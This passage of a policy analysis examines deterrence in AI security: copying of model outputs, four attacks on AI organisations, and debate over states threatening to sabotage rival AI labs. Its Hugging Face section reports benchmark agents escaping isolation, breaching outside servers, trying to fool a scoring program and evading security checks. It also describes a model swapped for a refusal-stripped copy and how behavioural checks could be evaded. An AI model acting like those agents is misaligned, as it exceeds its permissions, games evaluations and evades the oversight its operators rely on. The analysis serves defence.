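Improving security from 25% to 5% causes copying here, but improving it from 15% to 5% does not, because at 15% the rival would already have chosen to copy. The last row shows displacement in the opposite direction, where strong defences against copying make stealing the weights the better choice. A rival might also do both, since copying answers does not prevent it from trying to steal the weights.

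Data from several developers could help decide between the two explanations. If weight security drives copying, copying should rise more at developers that tighten that security than at developers that change nothing. Suppose suspicious exchanges rise from 10 million to 16 million a month at a developer with new weight security, and from 10 million to 15 million at one without it. Only the extra 1 million would suggest displacement. If low cost drives copying, copying should respond mainly to the price of access and the release of better models, as MiniMax's did.

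To tell whether better weight security led to more copying, researchers would need the dates of security improvements, the number of attempted intrusions, and counts of copying adjusted for better detection. They would also need to know whether intrusions increased after developers made copying harder. Developers publish very little of this. On present evidence, copying probably grew mainly because it was cheap, and less because weights became harder to steal.

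### Penalties for copying

An article in Just Security, an American website on law and security policy, argues that technical measures "will not deter Chinese AI labs" and calls for government penalties. These could include financial sanctions or placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The article is probably right that banning accounts does little to deter copying. Its argument is weaker against measures that make a model's answers less useful to copiers, because these reduce what a copier gains even if nobody identifies it.

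The US government has been slow to punish copying specifically. In its April memo, the White House promised to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

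A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule covers centres that provide large amounts of computing power, and some existing suppliers need permission to continue beyond 17 February 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access.

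The rule could therefore hurt a copier badly, but it is a poor deterrent to copying. It applies to companies headquartered in China, so Moonshot could not escape it by giving up distillation. In the attack inequality, a loss that a company suffers whether or not it attacks does not affect its choice. The rule might even encourage copying, because a company with fewer chips has more reason to save computing power by distilling another company's model. Anthropic argues, however, that large-scale copying also requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it.

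Lawsuits face other difficulties. Distillation itself is not illegal, so an American developer would probably have to sue over fraudulent accounts, breach of its terms of use or intellectual property. Even if it won, it might struggle to collect damages from a company with few assets in the United States. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some of the copying could amount to theft of intellectual property, NDTV reports. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their use of training data.

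Copying attempts did not visibly fall after Anthropic's public report in February and the White House's accusation in April. In November, OpenAI said it had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that copying had increased significantly over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic's more recent total is nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected copying, compared with 16 million in February. The two totals may cover different periods and companies, and better detection could explain some of the difference, so copying has not necessarily grown twelvefold.

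It is too early to tell whether the newest measures have reduced copying attempts. OpenAI released the models with its strongest safeguards on 17 November, two days before the computing rule took effect. If copying now falls at every developer, researchers will find it hard to tell which measure caused the drop. A fall at OpenAI alone would suggest that its safeguards were responsible, though researchers would still have to check whether the copiers had moved to other developers.

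## Attacks on AI organisations by insiders, unknown intruders and AI agents

Four attacks on AI organisations between 2023 and 2026 had no known government backing. An outsider got into OpenAI's messaging system, an intern interfered with model training at ByteDance, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and someone still unidentified replaced a model at Prime Intellect. All four attacks went ahead, so security failed to deter them. In the Hugging Face case, however, investigators could read the agents' reasoning, including that of some agents that decided against an attack.

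### An intruder in OpenAI's messages

Early in 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it.

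The executives reportedly believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders cannot check that belief, and the intruder's purpose is even less clear. Technical details could be valuable to a rival company, but someone without a buyer or a large number of chips could do little with them. The intruder may have wanted something to sell, or may have broken in for enjoyment.

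These motives call for different defences. If OpenAI had restricted its technical discussions to the teams that needed them, a thief would have had less to gain from a stolen account, but this would not have discouraged someone who only wanted to see inside OpenAI. Stronger login checks could have discouraged either kind of intruder by lowering the chance of success, unless the difficulty was part of the attraction.

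Keeping the intrusion secret probably did little to deter attackers. The police could not pursue the intruder because they did not know about the intrusion, so the chance of capture stayed close to zero. But announcing it would have shown other attackers that somebody had succeeded.

The incident also led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, to warn the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later disputed his description of its security. The executives may have been right that the intruder was a private individual, but if such a person could get into the messages, an intelligence service presumably could too.

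### A grievance at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It confirmed the dismissal that October, after rumours spread online that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said the intern had not disrupted its commercial projects or its large language models.

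Chinese media reported that the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources and had tampered with the team's code. ByteDance informed his university and industry associations. In November 2024, the state-owned newspaper Legal Weekly reported that the company was suing him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1m) and a public apology. The motive is less certain than the dismissal because it comes from press reports and the company's side of the dispute.

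A company can punish an insider much more severely than an outsider, because even an intern can lose his income, reputation and career. Suppose an employee values revenge at $20,000, has a 90% chance of success and faces almost no costs. If the penalty is equivalent to losing $500,000, sabotage is a bad choice when the chance of being caught is above 3.6%. Recording who changes the training code, and telling employees about the records, could be enough to deter him.

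An insider who goes ahead anyway must either expect not to be identified or not weigh the consequences this carefully. Better records help against the first kind of insider. Research on other crimes committed in anger suggests that the second kind is harder to deter, so a company has to rely more on restricting what each employee can change. If a second person had to approve changes to shared training code, an angry intern would need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

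A company can also give employees better options than sabotage. If the intern really wanted more computing time, a fair way to appeal against his team's decision might have discouraged him at very little cost. It would have raised V, the value of his best alternative, in the attack inequality. A similar offer would not work on an unknown outsider.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model powered the agents, and nobody had publicly identified their operator.

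The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

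OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

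| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but agrees that reasoning about the scoring led the agents to continue. The classification is uncertain because the investigators did not have time to check it in detail, and because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for much of their analysis, had itself taken part in the attack.

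The agents were interested in the scoring because many of their tasks seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. The agents had soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would examine their methods and reject those answers, so they hoped to find out how to fool it.

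The agents attacked Hugging Face in the mistaken belief that doing so could improve their scores. OpenAI's version of the program did not examine their methods, so the answers they already had would have passed. The attack's true reward, B, was therefore close to zero for an agent that cared only about its score.

OpenAI could have reduced that incentive by truthfully telling the agents that nothing on Hugging Face would help them. But explaining that the program checked only the answer would have encouraged them to cheat inside the test, so OpenAI would also have needed to fix the scoring.

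It would have been better to give the agents credit for stopping when a task was impossible. Like an appeal process for employees, this would have made the alternative to attacking more attractive. OpenAI says it is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop safely. Hugging Face could not have offered this credit because it did not set the test.

### Did low odds discourage the agents?

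The agents' written reasoning is a rare record of decisions not to attack. However, it may not show every cause of their behaviour, and the investigators could read only a small part of it themselves.

One agent considered tampering with the scoring program when it submitted its answer. It abandoned the plan after estimating that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its attempt in more than 20%. Failing the task served as a penalty for the agent, which had no fear of prison. The case clearly shows an agent deciding that an attack was not worth the risk, although the target was the test rather than Hugging Face.

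Other agents accepted much greater risks because they thought they had already failed. They believed the scoring program would disqualify any agent that had cheated to see its answer. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, reasoning that they had little to lose and might help the others. Threatening an agent with failure will not deter it if it already expects to fail. The same problem can arise with an employee who expects to be dismissed, which is a good reason to withdraw an employee's access before telling them they are dismissed.

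The attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly once it looked likely to succeed. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part before one of them demonstrated a working way in, and more than 90% took part afterwards. If Hugging Face had blocked that first success, many agents might have continued with other projects. But the successful agent also shared its method, and other agents urged their peers to join, so the better odds of success were probably not the only reason more agents took part.

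Finding nothing useful may have made the agents less likely to continue. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, but many of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended suddenly that morning. METR describes another leading agent that seemed to lose interest after its assistants found no connection between Hugging Face and the test. However, its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of computing budget instead.

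Stopping the agents in one place did not necessarily end their attacks. On 13 July, Hugging Face removed their remaining access. The agents returned to OpenAI's systems the same day, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. The lockout seems to have shifted their attacks to OpenAI, although so many agents had stopped by then that it may not have caused the change. In early July, OpenAI staff had rebuilt a compromised service and erased the agents' messages, but new agents had found another way to communicate by 8 July.

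Fear of being caught by people seems to have had almost no effect on the agents' behaviour. They often discussed how to get past automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from humans. A warning that somebody would review their work next week might therefore have achieved little, while a check that blocked their next step would have been harder to ignore.

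Some agents refused to take part, and one persuaded another not to send a deceptive-looking email to a researcher. They said the actions were unethical or outside the task. But these objections seldom changed what agents did. Many recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face and continued anyway.

Instructions and supervision may be more effective. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is promising evidence that a developer can discourage its own agents from such attempts, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. These measures also would not help against an outsider who gives an agent different instructions.

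Punishing the people who run AI agents could encourage better supervision and deter people from using agents for crime. But in this case nobody had decided to attack Hugging Face, so the threat of punishment could only have worked by making OpenAI more careful.

### A replaced model at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect runs AI models on its own computers for paying customers. On 8 November 2026, someone replaced its copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that anyone can download, with a version altered to stop it from refusing requests. The altered version answered customers' requests for about 53 hours.

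Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, published on 19 November, reports that the replacement performed as well as the original on two standard tests. Customers could therefore easily have missed the change unless they sent a request that the original would have refused.

| Test of harmful requests | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the replacement |
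|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The notice does not identify the attacker, give a motive or explain how the attacker got in. Prime Intellect was still investigating, but had found no evidence that anyone had recorded customers' requests, stolen credentials or reached its other models.

Theft is an unlikely motive, because both versions of the model were already public. The attacker may have wanted to run an unrestricted model at someone else's expense, but replacing the one that customers used was a risky way to do it. Other possible motives include harming those customers, embarrassing the company and proving that the model could be replaced. The attack could also have been a rehearsal for one on a more important model.

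Integrity checks could have discouraged several of these attackers. A company can calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and regularly compare it with that of the weights in use. It can also test the model's behaviour, for example by sending it ten requests like those in JailbreakBench. At the rates in the table, about 98% of tests on the original model would produce at least nine refusals, while more than 99% of tests on the replacement would produce at most one. An hourly test could have exposed the change within about an hour, cutting the attack's duration by 98%.

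That would remove most of the reward for someone who wanted to harm customers or use the model for days, but it would matter much less to someone who needed only a screenshot as proof. The check also has to be difficult to evade, because an attacker who controlled the route to the model could send recognisable test requests to the original model and all other requests to the replacement.

### What each attacker stands to lose

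The four incidents differ in how much anyone knows about the attacker, and in how soon the public found out.

| Target | Attacker | Apparent aim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reportedly a private individual | Unknown | More than a year afterwards |
| ByteDance | An intern, according to the company | Revenge for a reported grievance | About two months after his dismissal |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents | Mainly information about a test | 3 days after the attack ended, and 5 more for the attacker's identity |
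| Prime Intellect | Unknown | Unknown | 9 days after the attack ended |

An insider usually knows more about the defences than any outsider. This makes insiders harder to deter by bluffing but easier to deter with measures that work, because the company can explain those measures during training without publishing them. An insider also has a job, a legal identity and colleagues who might notice something odd.

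Outside intruders know less than insiders, and the threat of punishment is weaker because they can often remain anonymous. They may still give up if a break-in would take too long or yield nothing valuable. Intruders who value access itself are an exception, because they are rewarded as soon as they get in.

An agent may have no interest in money, revenge or its own freedom, and what it can lose depends on its task. Agents with a large budget have time to try many approaches, and OpenAI found that those using unusually large amounts of reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face incident. A smaller budget would have limited their persistence. But the agents recruited for the riskiest experiments often had little budget left, so a tight limit could also give an agent less reason to be careful.

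AI agents that work inside a company combine some features of insiders and outsiders. Like employees, they start with legitimate access to its computers, but the company cannot count on its usual penalties to deter them. The company does control their instructions, tools and training, which gives it more influence over them than over a disgruntled intern. It can also run the same test thousands of times under different conditions to find out what deters them.

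### Defences that do not depend on the attacker

Hugging Face had to respond before it knew whether it was facing criminals, spies or an accident at another company. Prime Intellect still had not identified its attacker when it published its notice. A defence designed for one motive can be excellent if the developer guesses the motive correctly, but useless otherwise. Bier's model of unknown attackers describes this difficulty.

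Suppose a company expects one attack that would cost it $10m and can afford only one new measure. Monitoring staff would deter every insider but no one else. Restricting what each account can reach would stop or deter half of all attacks, whoever was behind them. If the company puts the chance that the attacker is an insider at one in three, monitoring leaves an expected loss of $6.7m and restricting access leaves $5m. Monitoring is the better choice only if that chance is above 50%.

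The real choice is less stark because companies can combine measures, and some of them affect every kind of attacker.

| Measure | Insider | Outside intruder | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Needs help from a colleague | Gains less from a stolen account | Has fewer routes to try |
| Integrity checks | Cannot expect damage to last | Cannot keep an altered model in use | Cannot improve its score by tampering |
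| Quick detection and lockout | Is easier to identify | Has less time to find anything | May be stopped before it finds what it wants |
| Fewer valuable assets within reach | Can steal or damage less | Has less reason to get in | Has less reason to leave its task |

Limiting access would have been relevant to all four incidents. At Hugging Face, the agents began with user credentials that other people had accidentally left on the public internet, then moved from one system to others. Finding and cancelling exposed credentials would have removed one starting point, and stronger barriers between systems would have made it harder for the agents to move beyond it. Defenders can take both measures without knowing whether a person or a program holds the credentials.

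Detection deters only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, but the employees on duty advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents faced no consequence, so they had no reason to change course. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

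OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but if it is right, a prompt response would have prevented the attack. Such a response would have deterred future attempts only if later agents learned that similar behaviour would end their runs.

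Defenders also need to prepare their own tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack records. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) identifies Anthropic's models among those that refused. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

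A company can also discourage attacks by its own agents by putting the rules in their instructions and enforcing them consistently during training. It cannot do this with an outsider's agent, which may detect a defence only when an attempt fails.

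## Threats of sabotage between states and how secure a laboratory should be

Better security can also weaken a deterrent. A government able to sabotage another country's AI laboratories can threaten to do so, and the threat may discourage that country from building a model powerful enough to dominate its rivals. The threat works only while the laboratories remain vulnerable.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, say the major powers may soon threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say they are not calling for attacks on foreign laboratories, but they also suggest how to make the arrangement more stable, so MAIM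 is both a forecast and a recommendation. Delaney says in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that people debating MAIM have sometimes confused the two.

### How the threat would work

MAIM is a response to the prospect of superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. If only one country had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If the country lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore expect powerful states to threaten sabotage before a rival's project succeeds.

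Threats of sabotage between states are mostly deterrence by denial, but with the roles reversed, since other states discourage the AI project by making it likely to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that, unlike the threat of nuclear retaliation, the threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

A state would start with quiet measures and move to more destructive ones only if those failed. The table lists these steps and gives a rough judgement of how much a very secure laboratory would hinder each one.

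| Step | Example | Effect of very strong security |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out how advanced a project is | The rival learns much less |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly corrupting a model during training | Much harder |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disabling a data centre's computers | Harder |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centres | Little change |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | No change |

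Stealing a model's weights helps a rival keep up but, unlike sabotage, does not hold the leader back, because the original model still works.

As the table also shows, the main danger of strong security under MAIM is that it blocks the least violent options first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

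States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will risk sabotaging a rival's programme, but not that sabotage stops a determined state, since North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

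MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss what would provoke them, agree on ways to verify each other's activities, and avoid protecting their laboratories so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. There was a similar worry about American civil defence during the Cold War. Delaney adds that a country that prefers MAIM to an unrestrained race could build its data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

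### Terrorists before superpowers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would secure laboratories against terrorists first. They consider it implausible that a laboratory could keep out a superpower, but they think laboratories have to be able to keep out non-state actors, because governments cannot reliably deter them. A terrorist group, for example, may have no AI project of its own that a government could threaten to sabotage.

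On RAND's scale, this is closest to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Delaney is more explicit, and suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue SL5, the strongest protection. Weaker security lets rivals see more of a laboratory's work and makes their cyberattacks more effective, so they would have less reason to use missiles.

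It may be hard to keep terrorists out while leaving states a way in. Anyone who finds an unrepaired flaw can exploit it, and AI may help weaker groups find flaws that only intelligence services could find before. A terrorist group could also easily afford some attacks. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a report by the company Gladstone AI that describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre.

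A state that steals a model may fail to protect its copy. If its security is worse than the original developer's, criminals could steal the weights from the state. A laboratory that tolerates theft by governments could therefore lose its model to the criminals it tried to keep out.

Contrary to Delaney's suggestion, Arnold, a political scientist, wants the most dangerous models kept in secure data centres that the government audits, with official vetting of staff and rules that treat the models as state secrets. Less dangerous models would face lighter requirements or none. He argues that the work must start early, because secure buildings and supply chains take years to prepare while models improve within months. The SL5 draft begins with long preparations for the same reason.

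American policy in August 2025 was much less strict than Arnold wanted. By his account, the government's AI Action Plan favoured minimal oversight. A bill with support from both parties, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have had the National Security Agency's AI Security Center write a guide to protecting highly sensitive systems. The bill was still a proposal, and the guide would not fund new buildings or require companies to use them. This policy left laboratories vulnerable, as MAIM requires, but there is no sign that deterrence was the reason.

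### Red lines that rivals cannot see

A threat of sabotage is clearest when everyone knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A large group of AI systems doing this could give one country a lead that its rivals could never overcome.

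The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether this red line would work. A recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. It might also begin gradually. If AI does half of a laboratory's research one year and slightly more every month after that, no single month obviously justifies an attack.

Moving the red line to an earlier stage creates other problems. A model that improves at ordinary programming will probably also improve at AI research, so a strict limit would prohibit useful work. Developers often cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it after training. A foreign government has to judge the model's capabilities from outside the company.

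Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise limit. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no country has taken down the American power grid.

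The grid example is weak evidence because other countries may never have wanted to attack the grid, or may have feared conventional retaliation. A grid failure would also be obvious, while a gradual change inside a laboratory might not be. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they argue that small acts of sabotage could show a rival where the limit is, though this would work only if the rival correctly connected the sabotage to what its laboratory was doing.

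Even when a red line is clear, it is hard to tell whether a rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal acknowledges. They hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs good information to make a believable threat, but inspections would provide that information only after the threat had worked.

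An invented example shows how often poor information could lead a government to attack by mistake. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and spies flag 90% of these but also 10% of the harmless projects. Then 68% of alarms are false, and a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project. If tighter security meant that spies flagged only 70% of the real bids and 20% of the harmless projects, 84% of alarms would be false.

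### Could sabotage stop a project?

AI computing is spread across many buildings, companies and types of hardware. MIRI expects most attacks to cause delays. A developer can go back to a checkpoint if someone tampers with its training run, and turn off the power if someone attacks its machines. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached.

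Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that physical attacks would also be difficult, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced development needs data centres so large and hot that a country can't easily put them underground, and that it depends on fragile supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years. Both sides could be right, since it is easier to interrupt one huge training run than to shut down a country's whole AI industry.

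In the two sets of tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects slowed but continued. The sample is small, as MIRI acknowledges, and the players had no real data centres at risk.

A delay may be too little to deter a country that expects an enormous reward. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question whether even a believable threat would work. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country that stops voluntarily loses its programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed.

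This can be written as an inequality. Let G be the value of winning, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, K the cost of the project and L the expected harm from a wider conflict. If stopping voluntarily is worth zero, a country continues when

(1 − s)G > K + L

Suppose a country could win a prize of $1tn with a project that costs $100bn. If the only threat is sabotage of the project, so that L is zero, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the country. If the country also expects to lose $400bn in a wider conflict, a 50% success rate is enough. This is why MIRI thinks MAIM would probably rely on punishment, with a much greater danger of war.

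Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even if a country continued its project. The country would have to spend money protecting the project, which would leave less for research. In the example, if protection doubled the project's cost to $200bn, the threat of sabotage would deter the country at any success rate above 80%. But protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so it could either strengthen or weaken deterrence overall. MIRI adds that cautious leaders might give up at a lower risk than the inequality suggests.

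Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, with China as the country making the threat. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives a forecast of about 25%.

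These are one researcher's judgements, and the 25% is a poor estimate of how likely deterrence is. Delaney's second step is true only if China attacks. If the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, MAIM would have worked but the second step would be false. Most of the 25% therefore covers cases in which China carries out the sabotage.

### The risk of war

Rehman and colleagues warn that each side would watch the other's AI development almost with paranoia and could easily misread it. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

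An attack on a data centre could also look more aggressive than the attacker intended. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces. The same building may train a model, store hospital records and process military intelligence. The country attacked could not tell from a missile strike which of these the attacker wanted to stop, especially during a war over something other than AI, such as Taiwan.

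Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but blame them on the race for superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it is better to agree on gradual steps and ways to communicate. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM created the problem, but it is less persuasive against the charge that a formal policy of sabotage would make states more willing to attack.

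The disagreement partly depends on how quickly AI will change the balance of power. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questions whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so there would be no single moment at which a rival had to attack or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed this might act on it even if they were wrong.

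### Does better security encourage a race?

Protecting weights could give two competing countries more reason to try to develop the strongest model first. Without that protection, the loser could steal the winner's model, so the winner's lead would be short and the loser would not suffer much.

Let W be what a country gains from having the best model alone, L what it gets if only its rival has one (a different L from the one above), and M what it gets if both do. If the loser steals the model with probability t, winning is worth (1 − t)W + tM on average and losing is worth (1 − t)L + tM. The advantage of winning is the difference:

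(1 − t)(W − L)

If better security on both sides reduces t from 80% to 20%, this advantage quadruples. If only one country improves its security, its rival still has a stronger reason to race, because losing is now worse for the rival.

*Hot Take*, a short online essay, reaches the same conclusion by comparing two extremes. Nobody would invest much in a model that anyone could steal, but perfect security might let a model's owner dominate everyone else. The essay then points out that actual investment does not fit the first claim, since OpenAI raised $40bn with the stated goal of building human-level AI even though states could almost certainly steal its models.

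That investment has ordinary explanations. A company can earn money from customers even if a foreign government has a copy of its model. The thief may also have too few chips to use the copy well, which Delaney suggests could be true of China. In that case, stealing a model would not make the two countries equal, and security would affect racing less than the formula implies.

Weak security can also encourage racing if a lagging country expects to steal what it cannot develop. Suppose such a country would have to spend $50bn on data centres and would gain $100bn if it had a leading model to run in them. With a 20% chance of developing the model itself, it would lose $30bn on average and would stay out of the race. With a 60% chance of getting one, mostly through theft, it would gain $10bn on average and would join. If the leading developer secured its weights against theft, the country would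 again stay out.

Insecure weights may also reach people who take less care than either country. *Hot Take* sets misuse aside but acknowledges that it makes the case for security much stronger. Nobody seems to have measured how security affects the pace of development, and in theory it could either speed it up or slow it down. The risk to the public from stolen weights is more direct, so the argument about racing is a poor reason to leave them unprotected.

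### What a rival does when it cannot steal

A state that can copy its rival's best model has less reason to destroy it. Delaney gives this as one reason why China might never resort to sabotage. If China could keep stealing weights while American AI improved rapidly, the United States might never gain a large lead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting their rivals' models.

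An invented example shows how a rival's choice could change with the leading country's security. Staying level with the leader is worth $100bn to the rival, successful sabotage is worth $80bn because the leader eventually recovers, and an agreement to slow down together is worth $50bn. Costs include expected retaliation. The leader's security is weak at first, then blocks either theft alone or both theft and cyberattacks.

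| The rival's option | Calculation at first | Weak security | Theft blocked | Theft and cyberattacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights | 60% of $100bn, less $5bn | $55bn | $0 | $0 |
| Sabotage by cyberattack | 50% of $80bn, less $15bn | $25bn | $25bn | −$7bn |
| Build its own model | 40% of $100bn, less $20bn | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| Negotiate a slowdown | 30% of $50bn | $15bn | $15bn | $15bn |
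| Attack data centres physically | 80% of $80bn, less $60bn | $4bn | $4bn | $4bn |

Blocking theft reduces its chance of success to 5%, and blocking cyberattacks reduces theirs to 10%. The rival steals at first, turns to sabotage when theft is blocked, and builds its own model when neither theft nor sabotage is likely to work.

The result depends mainly on whether the measures that stop thieves also stop saboteurs. In the middle case, sabotage is the rival's best choice only if its chance of success is above about 44%. Most strong security would probably reduce that chance to below 44%, because it hinders both theft and sabotage. A developer that relied mostly on capping outgoing data would be more likely to turn thieves into saboteurs.

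The rival's choice also depends on the stakes. If staying level were worth $200bn and the other rewards also doubled, a physical attack would be worth $68bn, slightly more than a cyberattack in the middle case ($65bn) and more than building a model ($60bn). Stronger security would then have moved the rival from covert theft to a physical attack. This assumes that the rival expects retaliation to cost it no more than $60bn. Retaliation by a nuclear-armed country could easily cost far more, and if the expected cost exceeded $68bn, a physical attack would no longer be the rival's best choice in any column.

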